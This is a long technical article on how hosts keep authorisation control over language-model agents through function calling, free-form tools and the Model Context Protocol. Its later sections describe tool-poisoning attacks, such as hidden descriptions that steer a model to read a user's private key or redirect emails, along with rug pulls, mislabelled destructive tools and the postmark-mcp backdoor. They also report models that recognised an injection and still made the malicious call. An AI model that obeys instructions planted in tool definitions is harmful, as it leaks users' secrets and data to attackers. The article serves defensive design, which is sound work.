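# Function calling, free-form tool use and the Model Context Protocol: keeping authorisation control over language-model agents in operational systems

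## What function calling, free-form tool use and the Model Context Protocol are

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs other software to look up an order, restart a server or send a payment. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it can request such actions and read their results. A tool is an operation outside the model that software will run at the model's request. The host is the application that runs the model, receives its tool requests and decides what to do with them.

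Tools vary in how much harm they can do. OpenAI's developer guide lists both a weather lookup and a function that issues refunds. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) describes open-source software that lets an agent direct industrial machines in natural language. A wrong refund or machine command costs money or breaks something, so somebody has to settle in advance which calls to allow. Authorisation means deciding whether a particular caller may perform a particular action with particular arguments at a particular time. Designers give models access to tools in three main ways: writing a fixed set of narrow functions into the host, opening a free-form channel such as a command shell, or connecting the host to outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard.

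### One tool call from start to finish

Google uses household lighting as the example in its documentation. The developer writes a function, `set_light_values`, and the host declares it to the model by sending a definition with the user's message. The definition has a name, a one-sentence description and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the arguments the function accepts. The two arguments here are a whole number for brightness and a colour temperature that must be "daylight", "cool" or "warm". When the user types "Turn the lights down to a romantic level", the model returns a short structured message containing the function's name, a brightness of 25 and the colour temperature "warm".

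The lights do not change until the host's code runs the function. The code reads the message, compares the name with the functions it has, unpacks the arguments, and then either runs the function or does not run it. If it runs the function, it adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then writes a reply for the user or requests another call. OpenAI describes the same loop in five steps and places the third, executing code, "on the application side". One response can contain several calls or none, and the loop may repeat many times before the user sees an answer.

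So the model only writes a request, which other software acts on or ignores. Before anything runs, the host can refuse the call, change its arguments, check the user's permissions or ask a person. Even an attacker who completely controls the model's output cannot make the host run a function that the host's code blocks.

The developer decides how much to check at that point. Google's sample code checks that the function name matches, then runs the function with whatever arguments the model supplied. OpenAI's sample rejects any function name except `get_weather` and `send_email`, but it will send any text to any address. Teaching examples like these shouldn't be expected to include production safeguards, but they show that the loop works without a permission check.

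Some tools bypass the host. Anthropic's guide *Tool use with Claude* classifies tools by where their code runs. Claude's web search and code execution tools run on Anthropic's machines, and the developer normally receives only the results. Ordinary software still runs the code, but the developer can't intervene before it does.

The model supplies the arguments in a call, even when the user never gave them. Anthropic warns that if a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, some of its models may fill in New York and carry on. The results of the call return to the model as input, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, text placed in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), already mentioned a working exploit in which untrusted data from a tool led the model to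 take unintended actions. OpenAI advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask the user before any action with real-world impact.

### Three arrangements

Function calling is, strictly, a feature of the model. The model names a declared function and supplies arguments, and the host may then execute the call. Anthropic treats "tool use" and "function calling" as synonyms. All three arrangements can use this feature, so one can infer almost nothing about how tightly a system is controlled from the fact that it "uses function calling".

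A fixed function interface is a closed set of narrow, typed functions, such as `set_light_values`, that developers write, review and release with the host. Before release, the designer knows every function that the model can request and can read the code behind each one. Developers can also limit the arguments that the model supplies. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in values that the application already knows. If the application knows which order a customer has open, `submit_refund()` should take no arguments and the code should supply the order number, so that the model decides only whether and when to request the function.

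In free-form tool use, the model supplies unrestricted text, code, queries or shell commands. OpenAI's example is a tool defined by little more than its name, `code_exec`, and the description "Executes arbitrary Python code." Anthropic publishes a similar tool for Bash, a command shell, that keeps its session state between commands. The same tool definition covers both listing a folder and deleting it, so limits on the damage have to come from outside the definition, such as from the permissions of the account that runs the command or the network that the machine can reach. A developer can also restrict the text with a formal grammar. One of OpenAI's examples allows only dates and times, which makes the tool close to a typed function.

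A fixed function differs from a free-form tool in how much its arguments can express, but a function-style definition doesn't show this difference. OpenAI's launch announcement contains both `get_customers_by_revenue(start_date, end_date, limit)` and `sql_query(query: string)`, which are both typed functions with schemas. The first can only rank customers by revenue, while the second accepts any query the model can write in the database language SQL, including one that deletes records if the database account permits it.

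MCP is an open standard that lets a host discover and call tools offered by separate programs, known as MCP servers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host keeps a dedicated connection to each server, which may run on the same machine or elsewhere. For example, the code editor Visual Studio Code can connect both to a server for the files on the user's disk and to a remote one run by the software-monitoring company Sentry.

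The host mainly uses two requests to work with a server's tools. It sends `tools/list`, and the server returns its tools, each with a name, a description and a schema. To use one, the host sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. In an example from the Model Context Protocol specification's *Tools* page, the server lists `get_weather`, the host calls it with the location "New York", and the server returns text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The list may change between requests. MCP servers can also offer tools that aren't limited to a narrow function, such as the same page's sample tool `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a free-form query.

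### Origins and adoption

OpenAI released function calling on 13 June 2023, with versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that it had trained to recognise when a request needed a function and to respond with matching arguments. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, which made it public on 25 November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) complained that every new data source needed its own custom connector. In December 2025 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

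The current revision of the standard dates from 28 July 2026, and its maintainers plan the next for 30 March 2027. The July revision removed sessions. Each request now carries everything the server needs to process it, so any copy of a server can handle any request, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

MCP is now very widely used. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that developers have downloaded the official MCP software libraries 5 billion times. Monthly downloads rose from over 90 million in November 2025 to over 700 million a year later. Downloads don't count users or running servers, so they show growth better than scale. The number of actual calls would be a better measure. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls in August 2026 reached 98 times their January level,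 but the foundation gives no absolute count. The January level may also have been low, because OpenAI was expanding ChatGPT's support for MCP over the same months.

There is also some evidence of operational use. The Agentic AI Foundation relays figures from the cloud platform Railway, whose daily MCP users grew by more than 500% from July to August 2026. Deployments and logs were among the most common calls.

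*The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), an online tracker updated monthly, counted 64,935 servers in the official registry on 15 November 2026. Anthropic's directory for Claude listed just over 950 in July, according to the company's own *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), so the great majority of registered servers are not in that directory.

### Why MCP does not replace function calling

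Anthropic presented MCP as a replacement for "fragmented integrations". It governs the traffic between the host and the servers. The model takes no part in that traffic, so MCP does not replace function calling.

The Model Context Protocol overview describes the usual sequence. The host fetches the tool lists from all connected servers and merges them into a single registry for the model. The model produces a name and arguments, just as it would for a function inside the host. The host intercepts the call, finds the server that offers the tool, forwards the request and passes the result back. The definitions also match, since an OpenAI function and an MCP tool each have a name, a description and a JSON Schema for the arguments. A model may therefore have nothing in its input that distinguishes a weather tool in the host's own code from one on a stranger's server. The protocol leaves open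 how an application uses its model, so hosts can do this differently, but they normally present MCP tools as function calls.

The differences that matter for control are on the tool side of the host. They are who writes the tool's definition, when the list of tools becomes final, which code runs, and whose credentials that code uses.

| | Fixed function interface | Free-form tool | MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
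| Who writes the definition? | The host's developers | The host's developers or the model's vendor; the model writes the operation itself at each call | The server's developers |
| When does the tool list become final? | When the host ships | When the host ships, though the possible operations stay open | When the host fetches it, and it may change later |
| Which code runs? | Functions that ship with the host | Whatever the model writes | The server's code, on the same machine or elsewhere |
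| Whose credentials does it use? | The host's, or the user's by way of the host | Those of the account that runs the shell or query | The server's, or access that a user or administrator has granted, often through the OAuth standard |

These are typical answers, and real systems mix them. A bank could write its own MCP server with five narrow functions, freeze the list and release the server together with the host. The result would differ from a fixed function interface only in using MCP to connect the host and server. A function list can also grow during a conversation without MCP, because OpenAI offers a search feature that loads function definitions only when the model needs them.

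### The case for fixed functions and the case for MCP

With fixed functions, an agent that handles refunds for a shop chooses from a short list. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn to keep the choice accurate, though it calls this a soft suggestion. Each function's schema sets the types and allowed values of its arguments, and strict mode enforces the schema by restricting the model's output token by token. The same request should therefore usually produce the same call.

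The limits are enforceable because they sit in code that the model cannot edit. The refund function can cap the amount, read the customer's identity from the login session and reject a second refund on the same order. An attacker who hijacks the model can use only the functions the developers have provided, each within its own limits. That set of functions changes only when the developers release a new version. The designer can therefore work out the worst possible call before the system goes live, which is especially useful when an action is costly or irreversible.

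One argument for MCP is that it reduces the number of connectors needed. If ten hosts each need to reach twenty systems and every team writes its own connectors, the teams must build and maintain 200. If each host and each system implements the protocol once, only 30 implementations are needed. The people who know a system best can write its server, and every host benefits when they fix a fault.

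Running the server as a separate program can also help with security, because the server can hold the database password without the host or the model ever handling it. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all inputs, apply access controls and limit the rate of calls. A server that complies checks each call at the point of access to the resource, even if the host's own checks are poor.

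Finally, a shared protocol gives an organisation one place to enforce its rules. Since the July 2026 revision, every call to a remote server must carry the tool's name in an HTTP header, so a gateway (a relay between hosts and servers) can allow or block the call without parsing the message body. Server developers can expose chosen arguments in the same way, such as the region in `execute_sql`. A security team can then forbid a tool for every host behind the gateway with one rule. If the functions were built into separate applications, each application would need its own change. Microsoft already puts many tools behind a single MCP endpoint in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Tina Schuchman, who leads engineering there, credits this with "centralizing governance, identity, and observability".

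## How a schema limits what the model can write

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one according to those probabilities. In ordinary function calling, the model sees the schema and usually follows it, but it can still write "two" where a function needs the number 2. Strict mode prevents this with constrained decoding, which removes the tokens that would break the schema before the software picks one.

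### From schema to mask

The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid text. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Structured outputs*, this conversion makes the first request with a new schema slower, and the system then keeps the grammar for 24 hours from its last use.

As the model writes, the software tracks its position in the grammar and works out which tokens the grammar allows next. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens so that they add up to one. In slightly simplified notation from *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), an allowed token with probability *p* gets the new probability *p*/*Z*, where *Z* is the total probability of all the allowed tokens at that step.

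Suppose a function operates a valve, its `action` field allows only "open" or "close", and each word is a single token. The model gives "delete" a probability of 0.5, "open" 0.3 and "close" 0.2. The mask removes "delete", and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.5, raises "open" to 0.6 and "close" to 0.4. The output is always valid, and in 60% of cases the host receives an instruction to open the valve. The instruction does not show that the model gave "delete" the highest probability.

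Masking can also change which of two valid outputs is more likely. For example, suppose a field allows only "open slowly" and "close fully". The model gives "open" a probability of 0.6 and "close" 0.4. After "open" it gives "slowly" only 0.1, and after "close" it gives "fully" 0.9. Without a mask, the model would write "close fully" 36% of the time and "open slowly" 6% of the time. The mask checks only whether the next token is allowed, so it leaves "open" at 0.6 and then allows only "slowly". The model now writes "open slowly" 60% of the time. As *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains, an exact method would weight each token by the probability that the model goes on to complete a valid text from there. Computing that for every token is impractical, so researchers look for approximations, such as the correction in *The Parser Already Knows* (2026).

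### Leaving the model a way to decline

In the first valve example, the model put half of the probability on an action that the function doesn't offer. The user may have wanted something else, or the model may have misread the request. The best output might have been no command at all, but the schema didn't allow that.

A designer can let the model decline to call a tool or to fill in a field. By default, OpenAI lets the model answer without calling a tool, but setting `tool_choice` to "required" forces at least one call. A field can allow an empty value (null) or an explicit option such as "none". This matters more in strict mode, where OpenAI requires every field to be present, so a field that doesn't allow null must contain a value. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns that the model always tries to fit the schema, even when the input is unrelated to it, and may therefore invent values.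 The guide suggests telling the model to return empty parameters in such cases.

Giving a model the option to decline doesn't ensure that it will. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) paired each of 200 user requests with two lists of ten tools, one containing a suitable tool and one without. Three small Qwen3 models had to name a tool or answer "None". Using the same prompt in all three conditions, Lee compared free answers, answers cut off after one line, and one-line answers that a grammar restricted to the ten tool names or "None".

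The grammar made the models better at picking a tool but often worse at declining when no tool fit. In English, the smallest model's correct choices rose from 16.5% to 43% when Lee added the grammar to the one-line limit, while its correct refusals fell from 59% to 35.5%. Compared with free answers, correct refusals fell clearly in four of the six combinations of model and language, by 29.5 percentage points in the worst case. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. A list of permitted names raised one model's tool selection from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark, but lowered another model's score on a test of declining from 83.6% to 60.9%. Lee's largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the far larger models that most companies use. They are still a good reason to test a system with some requests that no tool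 can satisfy.

### What strict mode guarantees

OpenAI released strict mode on 6 August 2024. Its earlier JSON mode produced valid JSON but not necessarily the fields a developer had asked for (OpenAI, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024). In OpenAI's own test on complex schemas, a new GPT-4o model with strict mode followed the schema 100% of the time, compared with less than 40% for an older GPT-4 model without it. Some of that gain came from training the new model to understand complex schemas better.

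Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a guarantee that each call names a declared tool and that its arguments match the schema. The arguments therefore have the right types, every required field is present, and a field with a fixed list of values contains one of them. If a booking function needs a whole number of passengers, it gets the number 2, not the text "2" or "two".

The output may still not fit the schema if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or runs out of tokens partway through, as both companies document. Anthropic adds that its models may change the capitalisation of an allowed value, with no error message, and advises developers to ignore case when comparing values. A host that treats "Valve a" and "Valve A" as different devices could therefore have a problem even in strict mode.

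Strict mode may also be off when the developer believes it is on. If the developer leaves the setting out, OpenAI's newer Responses interface tries to convert the schema to a strict one and, if it can't, falls back to following the schema on a best-effort basis. The response then shows `strict: false`, which is easy to miss. The older Chat Completions interface isn't strict by default. Setting `strict: true` is safer because OpenAI then rejects an unsuitable schema with an error.

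Even when strict mode works perfectly, the argument values can be wrong. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) lists calls with a valid format, function name and argument types that still failed a benchmark because an argument was wrong. In one of them, the model chose the wrong value from a list of permitted values. The grammar can't prevent this error because it allows both that value and the correct one.

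A schema does not make the model choose the right tool. *Brief Is Better* (2026) restricted two small models to the valid function names, which eliminated invented names. Without any reasoning beforehand, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose a wrong function in 24.5% of cases, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so in 9.5%. With 32 tokens of reasoning first, both models always chose the right function, and the remaining failures were all in the arguments.

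Strict mode doesn't check whether a call is authorised. The grammar describes only the text of the call, so a refund request from a thief matches it just as well as one from a customer. Any limit that depends on who is asking, or on what happened earlier, needs code outside the schema.

### Which limits OpenAI and Anthropic enforce

The standard for writing schemas, JSON Schema, has features that strict mode doesn't always support. The two companies currently differ most on numbers.

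| Limit in the schema | OpenAI strict mode | Anthropic strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of values | Yes, up to 1,000 values across the schema | Yes, but capitalisation may vary |
| Minimum, maximum or multiple of a number | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | No |
| Text pattern | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | Simple patterns only |
| Number of items in a list | Minimum and maximum, except on fine-tuned models | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
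| Optional fields | None, but a field can allow null | Up to 24 per request |

A developer using OpenAI can put a maximum of 200 on a refund amount and have the decoder enforce it. On Anthropic's platform the same schema produces an error. Anthropic's examples avoid this by listing every permitted number, such as 1 to 10 for the passengers on a flight. This is impractical for amounts of money, where a limit of $200 in cents would need 20,000 values, so on Anthropic's platform the refund function has to check the amount itself. It should do so on OpenAI's platform too, because a maximum in the schema constrains only calls that go through the decoder.

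Anthropic rejects strict mode for its computer-use and browser-use toolsets, which let a model operate a screen or a web browser. It also allows at most 20 strict tools per request, and advises developers who have more tools than that to reserve strict mode for those where a schema violation would cause real problems.

Developers can also leave out limits that the decoder would have enforced. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) gives the example of Google Calendar, whose documentation limits a page of results to 250 entries. That limit appears only in the description, not in the schema, so the decoder permits 251. OpenAI advises developers to design arguments so that an invalid state can't be written down. Its bad example, `toggle_light(on: bool, off: bool)`, accepts a request to turn a light on and off at once. A single field with two allowed values avoids the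 problem.

### Free-form inputs and grammars

OpenAI's custom tools take free-form text, so the model can write a Python script as it would in a file, without packing it into a quoted JSON field. If the developer attaches a grammar, the decoder masks tokens as it does for a schema. The grammar can be a regular expression (a compact notation for text patterns) or be written in Lark, a notation for more complex languages.

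A grammar can make a free-form tool narrow. For example, a database tool's grammar could accept only queries that begin with SELECT, the SQL command for reading data, and name one particular table. Such a grammar is hard to write, and OpenAI may reject complex ones and recommends keeping them as simple as possible. It also warns that a model under a grammar can write very long or repetitive text that is valid but wrong. *OpenAI structured outputs*, by the developer Willison, reproduces a similar warning about strict schemas that Ted Sanders of OpenAI gave in 2024. Sanders wrote that failures become "rarer but more catastrophic" because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output. A limit on output length contains this, but the host should discard any call cut off at the limit because it is incomplete.

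### A narrow format can have a wide effect

OpenAI's `sql_query` example, a typed function that accepts any database query, still accepts any query in strict mode. Suppose an electricity company has a similar function, `run_sql(query)`, and a second one, `get_meter_reading(meter_id)`, which takes a meter number and returns the latest reading. Strict mode enforces both schemas equally well, but for `run_sql` it guarantees only that the call contains exactly one field, named `query`, with text in it. `DELETE FROM readings` meets that requirement as well as a query for one reading does.

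The second function is narrower because its developers wrote the database query in advance, and the model supplies only the meter number. If meter numbers have eight digits, a pattern in the schema limits the model to 100 million possible calls, each of which reads one meter and changes nothing. A reviewer can learn what all of these calls do by reading the function once, which is not possible for `run_sql`.

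This holds only if the code is sound. If the developers accept any text as a meter number and paste it into the query, an attacker can insert SQL commands through that field, and the function is nearly as open as `run_sql`. Even sound code returns any customer's reading to anyone who can trigger the call, unless other code checks who is asking.

A narrow schema doesn't guarantee that the worst valid call would do little harm. A function `shut_down_substation()` takes no arguments, so the model has none to get wrong, but one mistaken call could cut off power to thousands of homes.

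### Programs that call several tools

Programmatic tool calling falls between single typed calls and an open shell. The model writes a short program that calls the declared tools. In the version that OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes, the model writes JavaScript, which OpenAI runs in an isolated environment without direct network access, a general file system or the ability to start other programs. The code can reach outside systems only through the tools the developer has enabled.

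In the guide's example, a program calls two functions at the same time, `get_inventory` for a product's stock and `get_demand` for the demand for it. It pauses while the host runs them and returns 42 units available and 31 requested. The program then resumes, calculates a shortage of zero and passes on only that result. With direct calls, the model would have read both replies and done the subtraction itself. Using a program saves a trivial amount of text for two numbers, but a great deal for thousands of records.

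The host still receives each call to its own functions and can refuse it, so it can limit what free-form code does, depending on which tools the developer opens to the program. OpenAI also allows programs to call a shell, and a program with that access can do anything the shell can. Loops are also a concern because a program can call a refund function a hundred times before the model next receives a result, even if each call is valid on its own.

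OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for writes and for actions that need approval, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". It also tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call, wherever it comes from, and to design functions so that repeating a call does no further harm. The `allowed_callers` setting controls which kinds of call each tool accepts, so a developer could let programs call `get_meter_reading` freely but allow only direct calls to the function that disconnects a customer.

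### Does a rigid format make the model less accurate?

A strict format keeps tool calls tidy, but it may also make the model choose the wrong tools more often. Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, argue that structured calls do have this effect. In their method, the model writes a little reasoning in plain English, then lists every available tool with YES or NO beside it. A simple parser runs the tools marked YES. They compared this method with each model's built-in function calling in two invented services, customer support for a music venue and mental health support. They ran 6,400 trials across ten models and both methods, using sixteen messages per service, two versions of the prompts and five repeats of each. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools.

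Accuracy rose from 69.1% with structured calls to 87.5% with plain language, which also used 31% fewer tokens. The gains varied widely by model, with Kimi K2 improving by about 50 points and GPT-5 by about 6.

The format may not explain the whole result, because the method also makes tool selection a separate step and has the model go through the whole list of tools. None of the tools took arguments, so the study didn't test most of what a schema controls. The result also doesn't support the case for free-form tools, because the parser recognised only the seven or eight tools on its list, which made the set of possible actions as closed as in any fixed function interface.

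A replication by Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, covered 14 models and 8,560 trials. Plain language again scored higher, 62.3% to 47.4%, but this support is weaker than it looks. Two models produced 627 of the 755 errors with structured calls, and one of them has no built-in tool calling. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 18.8% with structured calls, against 85% in the original study, which suggests a fault in how the replication connected to the model. GPT-5 gained only 1.6 points from plain language, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 33.7 points, though on incomplete data. The replication also did not confirm the original study's finding that plain language made results much less variable.

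*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, using tests of six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Asking for a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, while enforcing it with a grammar lowered accuracy by 1.6. Letting the model reason freely first and format its answer afterwards recovered most of the loss. Three of the four commercial models tested lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, and the exception was an older model.

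Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer, as long as the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the grammar permits that answer. In the valve example, masking raises the probability of "open" from 0.3 to 0.6, which helps if "open" is correct. But if the grammar forbids the correct answer, masking reduces that answer's probability to zero. In their experiments on eleven open models, constrained output matched or beat unconstrained output under equal conditions.

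Test results are mixed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B but by 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The proof assumes that the reasoning is already finished, so it doesn't cover a grammar that interferes with reasoning. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) raises this concern for small models, which may need to write out intermediate steps that a rigid schema leaves no room for. Anthropic avoids the problem by not applying its grammars to the model's thinking. A strict format therefore probably reduces accuracy only slightly in recent commercial models, but the loss can be large in a small open model, and the only way to know is to test that particular model with and without the grammar.

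### The efficiency of code

The newer argument against single typed calls is about efficiency. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark. Each model attempted the tasks once with JSON calls and once by writing a Python script that called the same functions. Eleven of the 14 did at least as well with code. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.2% with JSON and 82.8% with code, while the older GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55% because incorrect line breaks crashed its scripts.

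Code helped most with long jobs, with an 18.8-point lead in chains of 12 or more calls. When a task needed many separate calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave some out above about 70 JSON calls, but it made all 100 with code.

These results provide little evidence about live systems. The functions only recorded their arguments. In the chained tasks, the model worked out the intermediate values itself, so the scripts didn't use the result of one call in the next. With a real meter or bank account, it would have been guessing those values. The samples were also small, and Patel and colleagues don't treat any single model's result as conclusive.

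*Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared direct typed calls, programmatic calls and a plain shell on office work. Agents with only a shell performed best overall and cost least. Programmatic calling came second. Its accuracy was similar to or slightly better than that of direct calls, and it used far fewer tokens, saving about 45,000 tokens of fresh input per task on one of the two benchmarks. But the paper recommends the shell only where the operator can isolate whatever the agent runs. Where security or compliance rules restrict what an agent may do, it recommends programs that can call only an approved catalogue of tools.

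## Who defines the tools and when the list is fixed

With a fixed function interface, the host's developers write the approved catalogue of tools and decide when it may change, and the list stays the same until the next release. With MCP, other people write the definitions, and the list can change without anyone on the host's side editing anything.

### How a host fetches the list

A server answers a `tools/list` request with the tools available to that caller at that moment. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification, the list may change over time and depend on the authorisation sent with the request, so a server can hide a deletion tool from junior staff. But the list must not vary from one connection to another, or as a side effect of other requests on the same connection.

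The rule about connections helps reviewers. If a hospital's security team fetches a server's list with the same authorisation as the agent on the ward, both should see the same tools. If the team uses an administrator's account, it may review a list that the agent never gets. The rule works only if the operator follows it, and an attacker can still show reviewers a harmless list and send everyone else a different one.

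Each list carries two caching hints, defined in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026). `ttlMs` is how many milliseconds the host may treat the list as fresh, and `cacheScope` controls whether different users may share a stored copy. The Model Context Protocol proposal for the feature explains that, without a lifetime, a host can't distinguish a list that changes once a day from one that changes every second. In the specification's example, the lifetime is five minutes. A host that fetches the list at 9:00 can use it until 9:05 without fetching it again, but the server's operator can change the tools at 9:01. If the server is down at 9:05, the host may keep using the old copy. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python library sets the lifetime to zero by default, so the list counts as out of date on arrival.

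A host can detect changes sooner by subscribing to change notifications, if the server offers them. When one arrives, the host should treat its stored list as out of date, even if the five minutes are not over. Long lists come in pages, each with its own lifetime, and a change between two page requests can leave the host with duplicate or missing entries. To compare the whole list with an approved version, the host should therefore fetch every page again from the start.

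These rules keep the list up to date, but they don't require anyone to approve it. A host can follow all of them and still pass a rewritten description to the model before any person has read it.

### Why the wording of a definition matters

A model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so developers write those descriptions as guidance on when to use a tool and what to do first. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that an MCP tool description is ordinary text with no limits on length or content. The schema's descriptions of individual arguments reach the model in the same way. Whoever writes a definition can therefore give the model instructions before the user has asked for anything.

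In tool poisoning, an attacker hides malicious instructions in a tool's definition. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks like a security check. Its description contains an instruction to read the user's private login key before any file operation. When the user asks for a new file, the model first uses a legitimate file tool to read the key. The poisoned tool never runs, so a host that checks only which tool the model has called finds nothing wrong. In another version, one tool's description makes the model change the recipient of emails it sends with a different tool.

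An attacker can also publish a harmless tool definition, wait for users to approve it and then change it. Security researchers call this a rug pull. In *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) argue that it works because hosts often record an approval under the tool's name and don't compare the current definition with the approved one. They also describe look-alike tools, such as one where an attacker copies the name, description and schema of a well-known company's document scanner and lists that company as the provider. Neither the user nor the model can then tell the copy from the original.

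Names can also collide by accident, as when two servers each offer a tool called `search`. The specification calls for unique names only within one server, so the host has to work out which `search` a call refers to. The host can add a server identifier to each tool name, but it shouldn't use the name each server reports for itself, because two servers may report the same one.

A fixed interface prevents these attacks as long as the host's developers write and review every definition themselves. It doesn't prevent prompt injection through tool results, which reach the model in all three arrangements.

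### How often poisoned definitions work

Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software-monitoring company Dynatrace, tested tool poisoning in July 2026. They connected each agent to a malicious server and to a legitimate one with five tools for files and web requests. They planted a secret in the agent's files and gave the agent a harmless task. They tested 45 attack scenarios with 18 models and 12 configurations, for 9,720 combinations. Eleven configurations used agent frameworks, which are libraries that connect models to tools, and one used OpenAI's interface directly. The malicious instructions were in a tool's description in 26 scenarios, and elsewhere, such as in the schema or the results of calls, in the other 19.

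The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict. In most of these successes, the agent made a call containing the attacker's address or read a planted file, but no data reached the attacker's test server. The researchers verified theft of the secret in 255 runs, 12.1% of the successes and just under 3% of all runs with a verdict. The theft count may be too low because about half of the successful calls went to the malicious server's own tools, which only recorded the call and sent nothing on.

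The choice of model affected attack success rates far more than the choice of framework. Rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the twelve framework configurations fell between 23.4% and 26.1%. No framework checked tool descriptions for malicious content. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it rejects duplicate tool names, which stopped 14 of the scenarios before they reached the model. Among the frameworks, smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, had the highest rate, 34.4%.

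Models have improved since 2025. Wang and colleagues tested 20 model settings with 1,348 cases built on 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average and in 72.8% for o1-mini, the highest rate. Even the model that refused most often did so in less than 3% of cases. In the newer study, Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs and failed in eight. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues recorded the calls that models requested without running them. Newer models are not always safer, since Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as Mistral Large 2.

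The low rates may not hold against a new attack, because Shaikh and Montaruli drew on published techniques that may have been in some models' training data. A model can also identify an attack and still carry it out. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection and then made the malicious call.

The researchers reported such weaknesses to four organisations, and all four declined to treat them as faults in their software. LangChain replied that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of the MCP software library wrote that protection against rug pulls comes from the host's review of tool calls, "not a notification the attacker controls". Each reply is reasonable by itself, since the maintainers of a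 general-purpose library can't know which servers its users trust. But a team building a host should assume that nobody has checked the definitions the host receives.

### The postmark-mcp package

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use was `postmark-mcp`, a package published in September 2025 on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Its publisher had no connection to Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses. According to Postmark, the impostor used the first 15 versions to win users' trust. The next version, 1.0.16, contained a backdoor that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside server, so the attack needed no poisoned description.

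The attacker had copied a legitimate project and added a single line, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, citing the security firm Koi Security. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, though that doesn't show how many organisations sent email through it. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, and lists password reset links among the exposed messages. A public database of malicious software added an entry for the package, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September.

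The new line was in the code that sent the email, so the tool's name, description and schema could stay the same. The model could choose the right tool and supply the right arguments, and the attacker would still get a copy of the email. Comparing definitions doesn't reveal this kind of change. Users could have avoided this attack by staying on an earlier version, or by checking with Postmark, which had not published an MCP server on npm.

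### Behaviour labels

Since March 2025, MCP servers have been able to attach labels, officially called annotations, that describe what a tool does. The Model Context Protocol project's guide to annotations explains four of them:

| Label | Meaning when true | Value if missing | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation step |
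| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things | True | Warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call does no more than making it once | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside sources, such as the web | True | Check the result for injected instructions |

The default values are cautious. A host that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and may return text from strangers. Many servers don't label their tools, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

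The server's developers write the labels on its tools, and the protocol doesn't check them against the code. An attacker can label a file-deleting tool as read-only, and a host that skips confirmation for read-only tools will run it without asking. The specification therefore requires hosts to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a host could use information it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The project decided to call every label a hint and let each host decide how much weight to give it.

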